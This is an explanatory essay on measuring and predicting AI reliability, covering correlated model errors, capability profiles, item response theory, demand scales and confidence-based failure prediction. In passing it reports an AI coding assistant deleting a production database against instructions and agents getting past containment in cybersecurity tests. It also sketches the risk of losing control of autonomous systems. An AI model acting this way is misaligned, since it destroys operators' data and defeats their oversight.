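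A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Part of the vote's poor result may also come from giving weak models the same weight as strong ones. The paper concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

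A second copy of the same model adds even less. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on one model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The second agent succeeded on only about 8% of the missions that the first one failed. One agent passed its work to the other, which could spread failures, but their failures were also correlated when they worked separately. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

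Adding agents also can't correct mistakes in the program that combines their answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point for three agents and a majority vote. If the voting program fails on 1% of tasks, the whole system fails on at least 1%, however many agents it has.

### One model in place of many experts

When a profession replaces many separate experts with copies of one model, a single error affects far more people. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same unusual symptoms, and an expert has a 5% chance of misjudging such a patient. If the experts err independently, about 50 patients will get the wrong diagnosis, and the number will usually be between 36 and 64. If a model always gives the same answer to these symptoms, and that answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

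Human experts aren't fully independent either, because they learn from the same textbooks and teachers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the number of wrong diagnoses would rise from 7 to about 98, compared with 218 for the single model.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth when N members have an average error correlation of ρ:

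N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By this formula, asking all three is worth about 1.2 independent opinions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, asking three people would be worth about 2.1 independent opinions.

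That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If researchers measure errors as the distance from a yes-or-no outcome, two forecasters who always answer 50% will have perfectly correlated errors without having learned anything from each other. The human range also comes from earlier research on other questions.

If firms all use the same model to screen job applicants, they could all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Not all of these rejections are errors, because some applicants may be unsuitable for the job at any firm. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants could benefit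 on average when all firms use one model, because those who receive offers would have more employers to choose from.

Copying one model also makes its failures easier to study. If one clinic discovers that the model misjudges certain symptoms, it can warn the others, and the developer can correct the error everywhere with one update. A thousand doctors each have their own weaknesses, and nobody can correct them all at once. But a patient who seeks a second opinion at another clinic may get the same wrong answer from the same model. Whether a shared model is safer or more dangerous therefore depends on how quickly its users find its mistakes and pass them on.

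### Assistants and unattended agents

How reliable a system has to be depends on whether a person sees its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist people, such as coding assistants, from agents that act alone, such as customer service bots. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, so an inconsistent assistant is mostly an annoyance. Variety can even be useful, since a brainstorming tool that always suggested the same ideas would be of little use. When an agent acts alone, its mistakes take effect before anyone can reject them. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it.

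An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may, in their view, be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The user of an assistant has to read its output anyway, so checking it takes little extra effort, and knowing the system's weak spots mainly helps her decide where to read closely. An unattended agent can do something irreversible before anyone reviews its work, so its operator has to decide in advance which tasks to give it.

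Systems A and B differ most in this situation. Suppose each completed task is worth $3, each error costs $100 and nobody checks the work. Running either system on all 1,000 tasks loses $2,000. But A's operator can withhold the weak group of tasks from it and gain $1,700 from the other 900, while B's operator's best option is not to use it.

Companies seem to give agents little independence so far. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study from February 2026 in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This may reflect caution about unpredictable failures, but laws, costs and the nature of the work could also explain it. Frequent intervention helps only if reviewers notice what has gone wrong.

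### Unevenness, accidents and independent action

Morris and colleagues argue that uneven ability can make an autonomous system less safe in one way and safer in another. A system with superhuman ability in a narrow field but little common sense could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which makes accidents more likely. But a very uneven system may also need human help to carry out a complex plan across several fields. The people helping could also watch what it does, so the risk of losing control of it might be lower than with a more even system.

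A simple calculation supports the second part of this argument. Suppose a plan requires success at five skills, and the chances of success at each are independent. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 20% at the fifth completes the plan about 19% of the time. One that succeeds 80% of the time at all five completes it about 33% of the time, although its average success rate is slightly lower. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that a rising minimum level of ability, with fewer gaps, may indicate that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans, including dangerous ones.

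This protection is fragile, because a developer could remove the weakness with one update, or the agent could get around it with a software tool or another model. A plan can also do harm even if it fails. An agent that is good at deleting files and bad at restoring them may do more damage than one that is mediocre at both.

Morris and colleagues offer both effects as hypotheses and call for research on how unevenness relates to actual risks. Some evidence already suggests that uneven abilities don't keep agents within the limits set for them. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents needed only the skills they were good at to get past their containment or affect real systems, though developers had reduced or switched off ordinary safeguards at the time.

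## Measuring reliability by domain and by task demands

The operator of system A could save money by checking one group of 100 tasks because somebody had already found that most of the system's errors fell there. Testers find such groups by building a reliability profile. Any way of sorting tasks into groups will produce some differences in error rates, if only by chance, so the differences help an operator only if they also hold for tasks the testers didn't use. Researchers can check this by setting some tasks aside, building the profile from the rest, and comparing its forecasts with the results on the tasks set aside. Setting aside a whole kind of task makes the check harder and closer to what happens when someone puts a model to a new use.

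### Accuracy by subject

The simplest profile gives one accuracy figure per subject, such as 78% for medicine and 42% for law. It is easy to understand, and many tests already sort their questions by subject. But each figure also depends on how hard the testers' questions were.

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly in both medicine and law. If the medical test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the law test has 20 easy and 80 hard, the model will score 78% in medicine and 42% in law without being any worse at law. Compared with forecasting the overall average of 60% for every question, forecasting by subject reduces the squared error by 13.5%, and forecasting by difficulty reduces it by 37.5%. If a law firm gave the model mostly easy questions, the 42% forecast would be far too low, but a forecast by difficulty would still be right.

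In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science. If the testers had repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40% with no change in the model. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same research, one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding test with the same label.

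The label may also be a poor description of what a test measures. For each of 14 tests, the ADeLe Team (Zhou and his co-authors) compared a list of the abilities it was supposed to measure with a list of those its questions actually measured. The best match was SciBench, a science test, whose lists contained five different abilities in total and had two in common. For nine tests, the lists had none in common. The standard is strict because a test counts as measuring an ability only if its questions require a range of levels of that ability. A test whose questions all need about the same level of reasoning would not count as measuring reasoning.

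### Item response theory

Examiners have a similar problem when candidates sit papers of different difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse such exams, estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Test designers call a the question's "discrimination", which is unrelated to the discrimination of a confidence score.

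The table shows the chances for two models on three questions, each with a = 1.5.

| Difficulty of the question (b) | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% |

A tester would learn less about which model is better from a question with a = 0.5. If the question's difficulty were 0, the two models would get it right 62% and 73% of the time.

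The estimates come from a record of which models got which questions right. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make those results most probable. A tester can then give a new model some of the same questions, estimate its ability from the answers, and forecast how it will do on the rest. As Zhou and colleagues point out, most versions of the theory can't forecast results on a new question, because its difficulty can't be estimated until some systems have answered it. They mention one exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates difficulty from features of the question.

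The two-parameter formula also assumes that a single number, its ability, describes each model. If a is positive for every question, a model with higher ability is more likely to answer each one correctly, and two models with equal ability are equally likely to do so. If a is also the same for every question, the order of difficulty is the same for every model.

Uneven models break these assumptions. In the tests of telling time, OpenAI's o1 did far better than Gemini 2.0 on the calendar questions but worse on the clock questions. No pair of values for θ fits both results, because each requires a different model to have the higher ability. Fitting a single value to each model anyway would produce a compromise that forecasts poorly on at least one of the tasks. Giving each model several abilities solves this, but requires deciding which abilities to include and which questions need them.

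Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks to give each model a single score. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale is unstable, since a model's score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the analysis, and these change every few months. The team promotes a rival method, but its objection follows from how the scores are estimated. The instability matters less for comparing the overall strength of today's models. For an operator looking for weak spots, the bigger drawback is that two models with the same score get the same forecast on any given task.

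### Rating what a task demands

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an alternative with the high jump. If an athlete has cleared the bar on 85% of her attempts, we can't predict her next jump without knowing how high the bars were. If we know she can clear two metres, we can expect her to fail at three.

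Zhou and colleagues created 18 scales to measure what a question demands of a language model, and described the demands at each level from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and on most of these, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. Another scale measures how unusual the question is, which should help predict failures in models that do worse on rare tasks. The last measures how long a competent person would need to answer. A sheet of ten simple sums scores higher on this scale than a single sum, but no higher on quantitative reasoning.

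OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales and on how hard the answer would be to guess. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The rank correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. GPT-4o applied criteria that people had written, and the ratings can be tested by how well they predict results, so using one language model to rate questions for others need not be circular.

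The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models, of which o1 was the most accurate. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. They used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring, so that a failure in chemistry, for example, was less likely to be due to difficult logic. They defined a model's ability as the level at which its curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3.

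A profile of 18 such abilities can explain a failure. If a model's ability is at level 2 on one scale and a question demands level 4, the model will probably fail even if its other abilities are strong. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason before answering did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, questions about other people's beliefs. The finding about beliefs comes from only about 300 questions.

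A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time on questions at level 4.3, so an operator has to stay below that level to use it safely. How far below depends on the slope of the curve. If the curve follows the two-parameter formula with a slope of 2, the model succeeds on 93% of questions at level 3 and reaches 95% at about level 2.8. With a slope of 0.5, it succeeds on only 66% at level 3 and doesn't reach 95% even at level 0. In the study, the curves for attention were steep and those for knowledge of social science were much flatter. An operator therefore needs the whole curve, but the charts that summarize a model's profile show only the 50% points.

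### Forecasts for new tasks and new benchmarks

To test whether the ratings predict failures, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each model. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used only a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained a second kind of assessor on the average of each question's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict the result from the question's text.

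The table shows the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| What the assessor used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model, but training an assessor on them took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for each fine-tuned model. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word vectors failed. Forecasts based on the word vectors had an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o, so its right answers tended to get lower forecasts than its wrong ones. An assessor that has learned to associate certain words with failure in one benchmark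 can be misled when the same words appear in an easier one.

The forecasts based on the ratings were also well calibrated. Even on new benchmarks, the forecast chance of success differed from the actual share of correct answers by about four percentage points on average.

On new benchmarks, forecasts worsened more for o1, the strongest model, than for GPT-4o. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. At an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model described earlier had to withhold about half of its right answers to avoid most of its errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough for o1, and that some made demands the others didn't cover. Better test questions could fix both problems.

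Some failures of strong models may also have little to do with demands that people recognize. The question about walking to the car wash would probably get low ratings on nearly every scale, so an assessor would predict success, and for many models that prediction would be wrong.

Microsoft says the same method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which applies to new questions from familiar tasks and isn't the share of forecasts that prove correct. That share would also be a misleading measure for a strong model. o1 got 84% of the questions right, so always forecasting success for it would be correct 84% of the time but would never identify a failure.

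### Models that have outgrown the scales

Zhou and colleagues released their study in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends the profiles to 21 models. On every scale, at least one model now has an ability above 5. On the time scale, a level 5 task would take a competent person at least 16 hours.

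However, no question is rated above level 5, so scores above 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. The strongest models' scores depend on how often they fail questions well within their abilities. According to the post, the profiles also exclude Anthropic's Claude models and any use of software tools, and cover only text. They therefore can't cover misread images, the main source of errors in Humanity's First Exam.

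Unevenness causes a further problem, which the post illustrates with a model that has an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. If the model fails a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, the likely reason is its weakness in natural science. But because the demand on formal science is higher, the method counts the failure against the model's ability in formal science and leaves the question out when it measures natural science. The resulting profile would understate the model's ability in formal science and could miss its weakness in natural science. This problem affects the assessors less, because they use all 19 ratings of a question together and don't take the ability scores as input.

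### Matching a profile to a job

A company deciding which tasks to give a model needs to know what those tasks demand, but it rarely has test questions that represent them. Prunty and colleagues therefore asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each of 18 capabilities was for their work. The list overlaps with Zhou's but includes more about memory, self-control and understanding of objects and space. The researchers then combined the answers with profiles of six AI systems to estimate how well each system suited each task.

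Employees are well placed to describe what their work requires, and those requirements change more slowly than models do. When a new model comes out, the company has to update only the model's profile. Performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, so a company might gain more from choosing the right tasks for a model than from choosing the right supplier. The employees' answers also suggested that different kinds of work rely on much the same core capabilities. If so, the scores will distinguish between tasks less sharply than a company might hope.

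An importance rating doesn't measure how much of a capability a task needs. Suppose a task depends on three capabilities, with importance weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. A model with levels of 5, 5 and 1 has a weighted average of 4.6, and a model with a level of 4 on each has an average of 4.0. If the task requires at least level 3 on all three, the first model will usually fail and the second will usually succeed. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets such a minimum, and they recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

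The researchers tested their method on synthetic agents with known capabilities and recovered those capabilities from the agents' answers. This supports inferring a capability profile from test results. It doesn't show whether the suitability scores predict errors at work, but a company could check that by comparing the scores with the results of its pilots.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who compared two Gemini models with people on mathematics and visual puzzles, also proposed a single number for how uneven a model is. For each task i, they subtract the average human score μᵢ from the model's score xᵢ and divide by the standard deviation σᵢ of the human scores:

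zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

They limit each result to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme task can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values over the N tasks:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N),

where z̄ is their average. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The highest possible value is 3.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had values of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles. Their average is 0.49, and each value is about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50. With only two tasks, the index is always half the distance between the two values. Gemini 3 Pro had values of 2.29 and 0.47, which average 1.38, and a lower index of 0.91.

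A different choice of tasks could reverse the result. If the researchers had added a third task on which both models were at least three standard deviations below people, such as reading clocks, the index would have risen from 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the newer model's weakest task and its other tasks would have been wider. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the tasks. A tester can start from a list of cognitive abilities (the leading psychological theories have about ten to twenty), practical skills (one European list has about 14,000), or the tasks that people actually give to models. Each list could produce a different index for the same model.

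The index also depends on which people provide the comparison. Morris and colleagues compared the mathematics scores with those of experts and the puzzle scores with a general population average. If ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 in mathematics with a standard deviation of 1, both Gemini models would reach the upper limit of 3, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26. Expert averages can also vary with who counts as an expert. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts experts' average on the science questions of GPQA Diamond at about 70%, while Stanford HAI's report puts it at 81.2%. A model that scored 75% would outperform experts only by the first figure.

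Romero and colleagues propose measuring every task against the whole world population instead. They define a question's level as −log(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly, and they estimate the base of the logarithm separately for each scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. On scales adjusted this way, current models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

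Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to extrapolate from the people who had taken each test to the world population. They found small errors when they checked the extrapolations on groups within the existing samples, but it is easier to estimate results for a test's other participants than for people who have never taken it. In its post, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used some of the same data but considered the extrapolation to the whole world too fragile. It compared models with actual results from 13- and 14-year-old pupils instead, and estimated that models overtook good pupils of that age between mid-2023 and mid-2024 wherever the data allowed a comparison.

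Even with an ideal set of tasks and people, the jaggedness index wouldn't measure how predictable a model's failures are. Suppose people average 50% on each of ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and two models also have an overall accuracy of 50%. The first model gets half the questions right on each task. Its index is 0, and a user can do no better than forecast a 50% chance of success on every question. The second model gets everything right on five tasks and everything wrong on the other five. Its values are all 3 or −3 after the limit is applied, so its index is 3, the highest possible, but someone who knows its profile can forecast every result.

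Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured jaggedness with the jaggedness its users perceive. This comparison comes closer to measuring predictability because it accounts for what users expect. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get good results from the model, or that the tests don't resemble their work.

### Trees of weaknesses

The scales and subjects described so far divide the tasks in ways that people chose in advance. Testers can also search the results for groups of questions that a model often gets wrong. In EvalTree, a method from 2025, a language model names the skill that each question requires, and a program groups similar skills into a tree, with broad skills such as algebra dividing into narrower ones such as factoring polynomials. Testers then look for branches with a high error rate.

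A tree can reveal a weakness that a broad category hides. If a model is wrong on 40% of 20 questions about one narrow skill and 10% of the other 180 questions in the category, its overall error rate is 13%, which might not attract attention. The branch's name is also a short description of what to check. Users can use a branch's error rate as the forecast for a new question that belongs to it, but they have no forecast for a question that fits no branch.

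Searching many small branches will also turn up false weaknesses. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions of every kind, and a tree has 100 branches with 20 questions each. About four branches will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. On new questions from those branches, the error rate would return to about 10%, and an operator who had assigned reviewers to them would have wasted the reviewers' time. A stricter statistical threshold reduces false alarms but also hides some real weaknesses. The most direct check is to write new questions for each suspicious branch and test the model again.

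### Forecasting scores from a description

Sometimes an operator has a description of a task but no test for it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can forecast a benchmark score from a description alone. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published research. For each result, a language model described the task, the data and the scoring method, leaving out the dataset's name and any results. A forecasting model then estimated the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

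The best forecaster, GPT-5, was off by an average of 14.8 points on results from 2025, compared with 23.0 points for predicting the average score on every task. On results from 2023 and 2024, GPT-5 was off by 14.7 points and the average-score prediction by 21.4. Many of the 2025 papers appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, so the similar errors suggest that it wasn't just recalling published scores. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning made 140 forecasts from the same kind of description. They were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average score, so even people in the field gained little from the descriptions.

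GPT-5 was more useful for ranking. When two parts of the same dataset differed only in content, it usually ranked them correctly by difficulty, and did so more often when their scores differed widely. It was right nearly 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B, a smaller model whose score forecasts were only about five points worse. Park and colleagues propose using such forecasts to decide which benchmarks to build first. A hospital with time to test only three of its ten kinds of document could likewise start with the three that have the lowest forecast scores.

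An error of 15 points is too large for deciding what to leave unchecked. If the forecast is 85% and the true score is 15 points higher or lower, the model could be wrong on none of the tasks or on 30% of them. Forecasts may also be worse for a new model, because less has been published about it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had appeared in hundreds of papers by the time GPT-5 forecast their scores, so GPT-5 could have learned their general strengths and weaknesses even if it had never seen a particular result.

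## Predicting failure on a single case

A reliability profile gives every task in a group the same forecast. If a model copies the wrong dose from 5% of typed letters, a clerk who has time to check only some of them needs an estimate for each letter to choose which to check. That estimate can come from the model's stated confidence, its internal probabilities, the variation among its repeated answers, its internal activations, or a separate assessor that reads the task.

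### Choosing a threshold

With any of these methods, the operator sets a threshold, relies on outputs that score above it and hands over the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this "reject option" to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for weighing errors against rejections. Two figures describe the result: coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

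The table ranks ten hypothetical answers by confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the operator accepts the answer in that row and all those above it.

| Case | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | right | 50% | 20% |
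| 6 | 80% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. An operator who tolerates a 15% error rate can accept seven answers, but one who tolerates 10% can accept only three, because the model was confident but wrong on case 4. If that answer had been right, the first seven answers would have contained no errors. The AUROC here is 0.76, which is typical of the methods below.

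Someone who knows what errors cost can set the threshold for accepting answers to minimize the total cost. Suppose she has ten cases, handing one over costs $2, and the person who receives it makes no mistakes. If an error costs $5, she should accept seven answers and hand over three cases, for a total of $11 including one error. If an error costs $20, she should accept only three answers and hand over seven cases, which costs $14 with no errors.

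*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses the same choice as a score. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and a handover earns nothing, so the average score is

coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

As under the marking rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, accepting answers scores better than abstaining throughout only if more than a share τ of them are right, but this condition alone doesn't identify the best threshold. With τ at 0.8, accepting seven answers, 86% of them right, scores 0.04. Accepting only the first three scores 0.06, because only 75% of the answers to cases 4 to 7 are right.

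A threshold chosen from ten cases depends mostly on luck. If the model were wrong on 30% of such answers and its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, its three most confident answers would all be correct about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate above a threshold is below 10%, a tester needs 29 answers above it without an error.

A method's reported accuracy can also mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on answered questions leaves out how many questions a system declined to answer to achieve it. A fairer test compares the error rates of two methods when both answer the same share of questions.

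### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This adds only a few words to each reply and works with any chatbot, but models often report high confidence in nearly every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that researched their answers as agents. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence of 90% or higher in 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Reviewing only the other five answers would have caught 4 of about 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried.

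More accurate models aren't always better at predicting failure on a single case. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model, but its calibration error was 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated, although it got only 41% right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found lower Brier scores for larger models within each family, but a recent small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

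A model can also state its confidence before it attempts a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were badly stated or already solved, and checked the proofs with a program.

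| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only 9 of the 87 conjectures, or 10%. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is limited, because there were only nine successes and a single argument accounted for three of them. Still, the result shows why an operator should set a threshold from past results, not from the forecast percentages alone.

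### Token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and averaging their logarithms reduces the effect of length. The calculation takes almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to the probabilities. The result measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. For example, a model that almost always names Paris as the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which makes each answer look doubtful.

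A related method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True", which requires a second short run. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared such self-checks with average token probabilities. For Qwen-7B, a small open model, the self-check raised the share of school science questions the model could answer at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the self-check reduced the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summing the log probabilities reduced it to 37.5%. Operators therefore have to compare the methods on their own tasks.

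Token probabilities can also warn of an error before the model answers. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict errors on figurative language, such as "Washington" used to mean the American government. They measured the surprisal of each token in the question, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. On the hardest datasets, simple averages over the question detected none of the errors of several larger models. Combining several measures, including peak surprisal, worked better on every dataset. The gains were largest for very small models, so the method may help less with leading ones.

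### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times, with random word choice switched on, shows how much its answers vary. The simplest score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A program can count matching answers directly when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but when they are sentences it has to determine whether two answers mean the same thing.

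Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and eight answers mean Paris while two mean Lyon. The entropy over meanings is 0.72 bits, regardless of how the answers are worded. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 3.3 if all ten had different meanings. High entropy is a reason to pass the question to someone else.

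Sampling 15 answers costs about 15 times as much as sampling one, plus the cost of comparing them. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed models. It suits questions better than actions, because an agent can't send a payment 15 times to see whether the results agree.

### Probes that read activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into an estimated chance of success. Researchers fit the weights using questions on which they know whether the model succeeded. The probe takes very little compute to run, but using it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

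Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested small Qwen models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and programming. The table shows the mathematics results for GPT-OSS-20B. A success means that the most common of five answers was right, and the last three columns give each predictor's AUROC.

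| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The linear probe became less useful as the model reasoned more and made fewer errors. The non-linear probe did better, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't use. But the high-effort figures are uncertain. They are averages over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model got two of those wrong. If each set counts equally, a third of the average AUROC depends on how the probe ranked those two errors.

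Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems for which they had pupils' results. The probes predicted how hard a problem was for pupils (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). But the probes' forecasts of the model's success predicted its failures better than the pupils' difficulty scores did. A teacher's sense of which problems are hard would therefore be a weaker guide to the model's failures than the probes.

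The researchers also used the probes to choose among models. For each question, they picked the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the forecast chance of success, c is the cost and λ is the weight given to saving money. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70% lower cost. Choosing a cheaper model this way tolerates some forecast errors, because a poorly chosen model often still gives the right answer.

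Probes, which read a model's activations, don't always detect errors better than simpler signals do. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, and confidence measures taken from the output detected errors better than probes in every model above 410 million parameters. But those measures are available only once the model has started to answer, while a probe can give a warning beforehand.

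### Assessors and PredictaBoard

An assessor can forecast success from the text of the task alone, so the operator needs no access to the model's internals and can avoid paying for runs that are likely to fail. But someone first has to run the model on thousands of tasks with known answers, and repeat this when a new version behaves differently.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a model together with its assessor. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails, since its results are easy to predict. The test plots the model's accuracy on the tasks the assessor accepts against the share it rejects, which is a risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed. The main score, called the "predictably valid region", is the largest share of tasks the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them within 5%, 10% or 20%.

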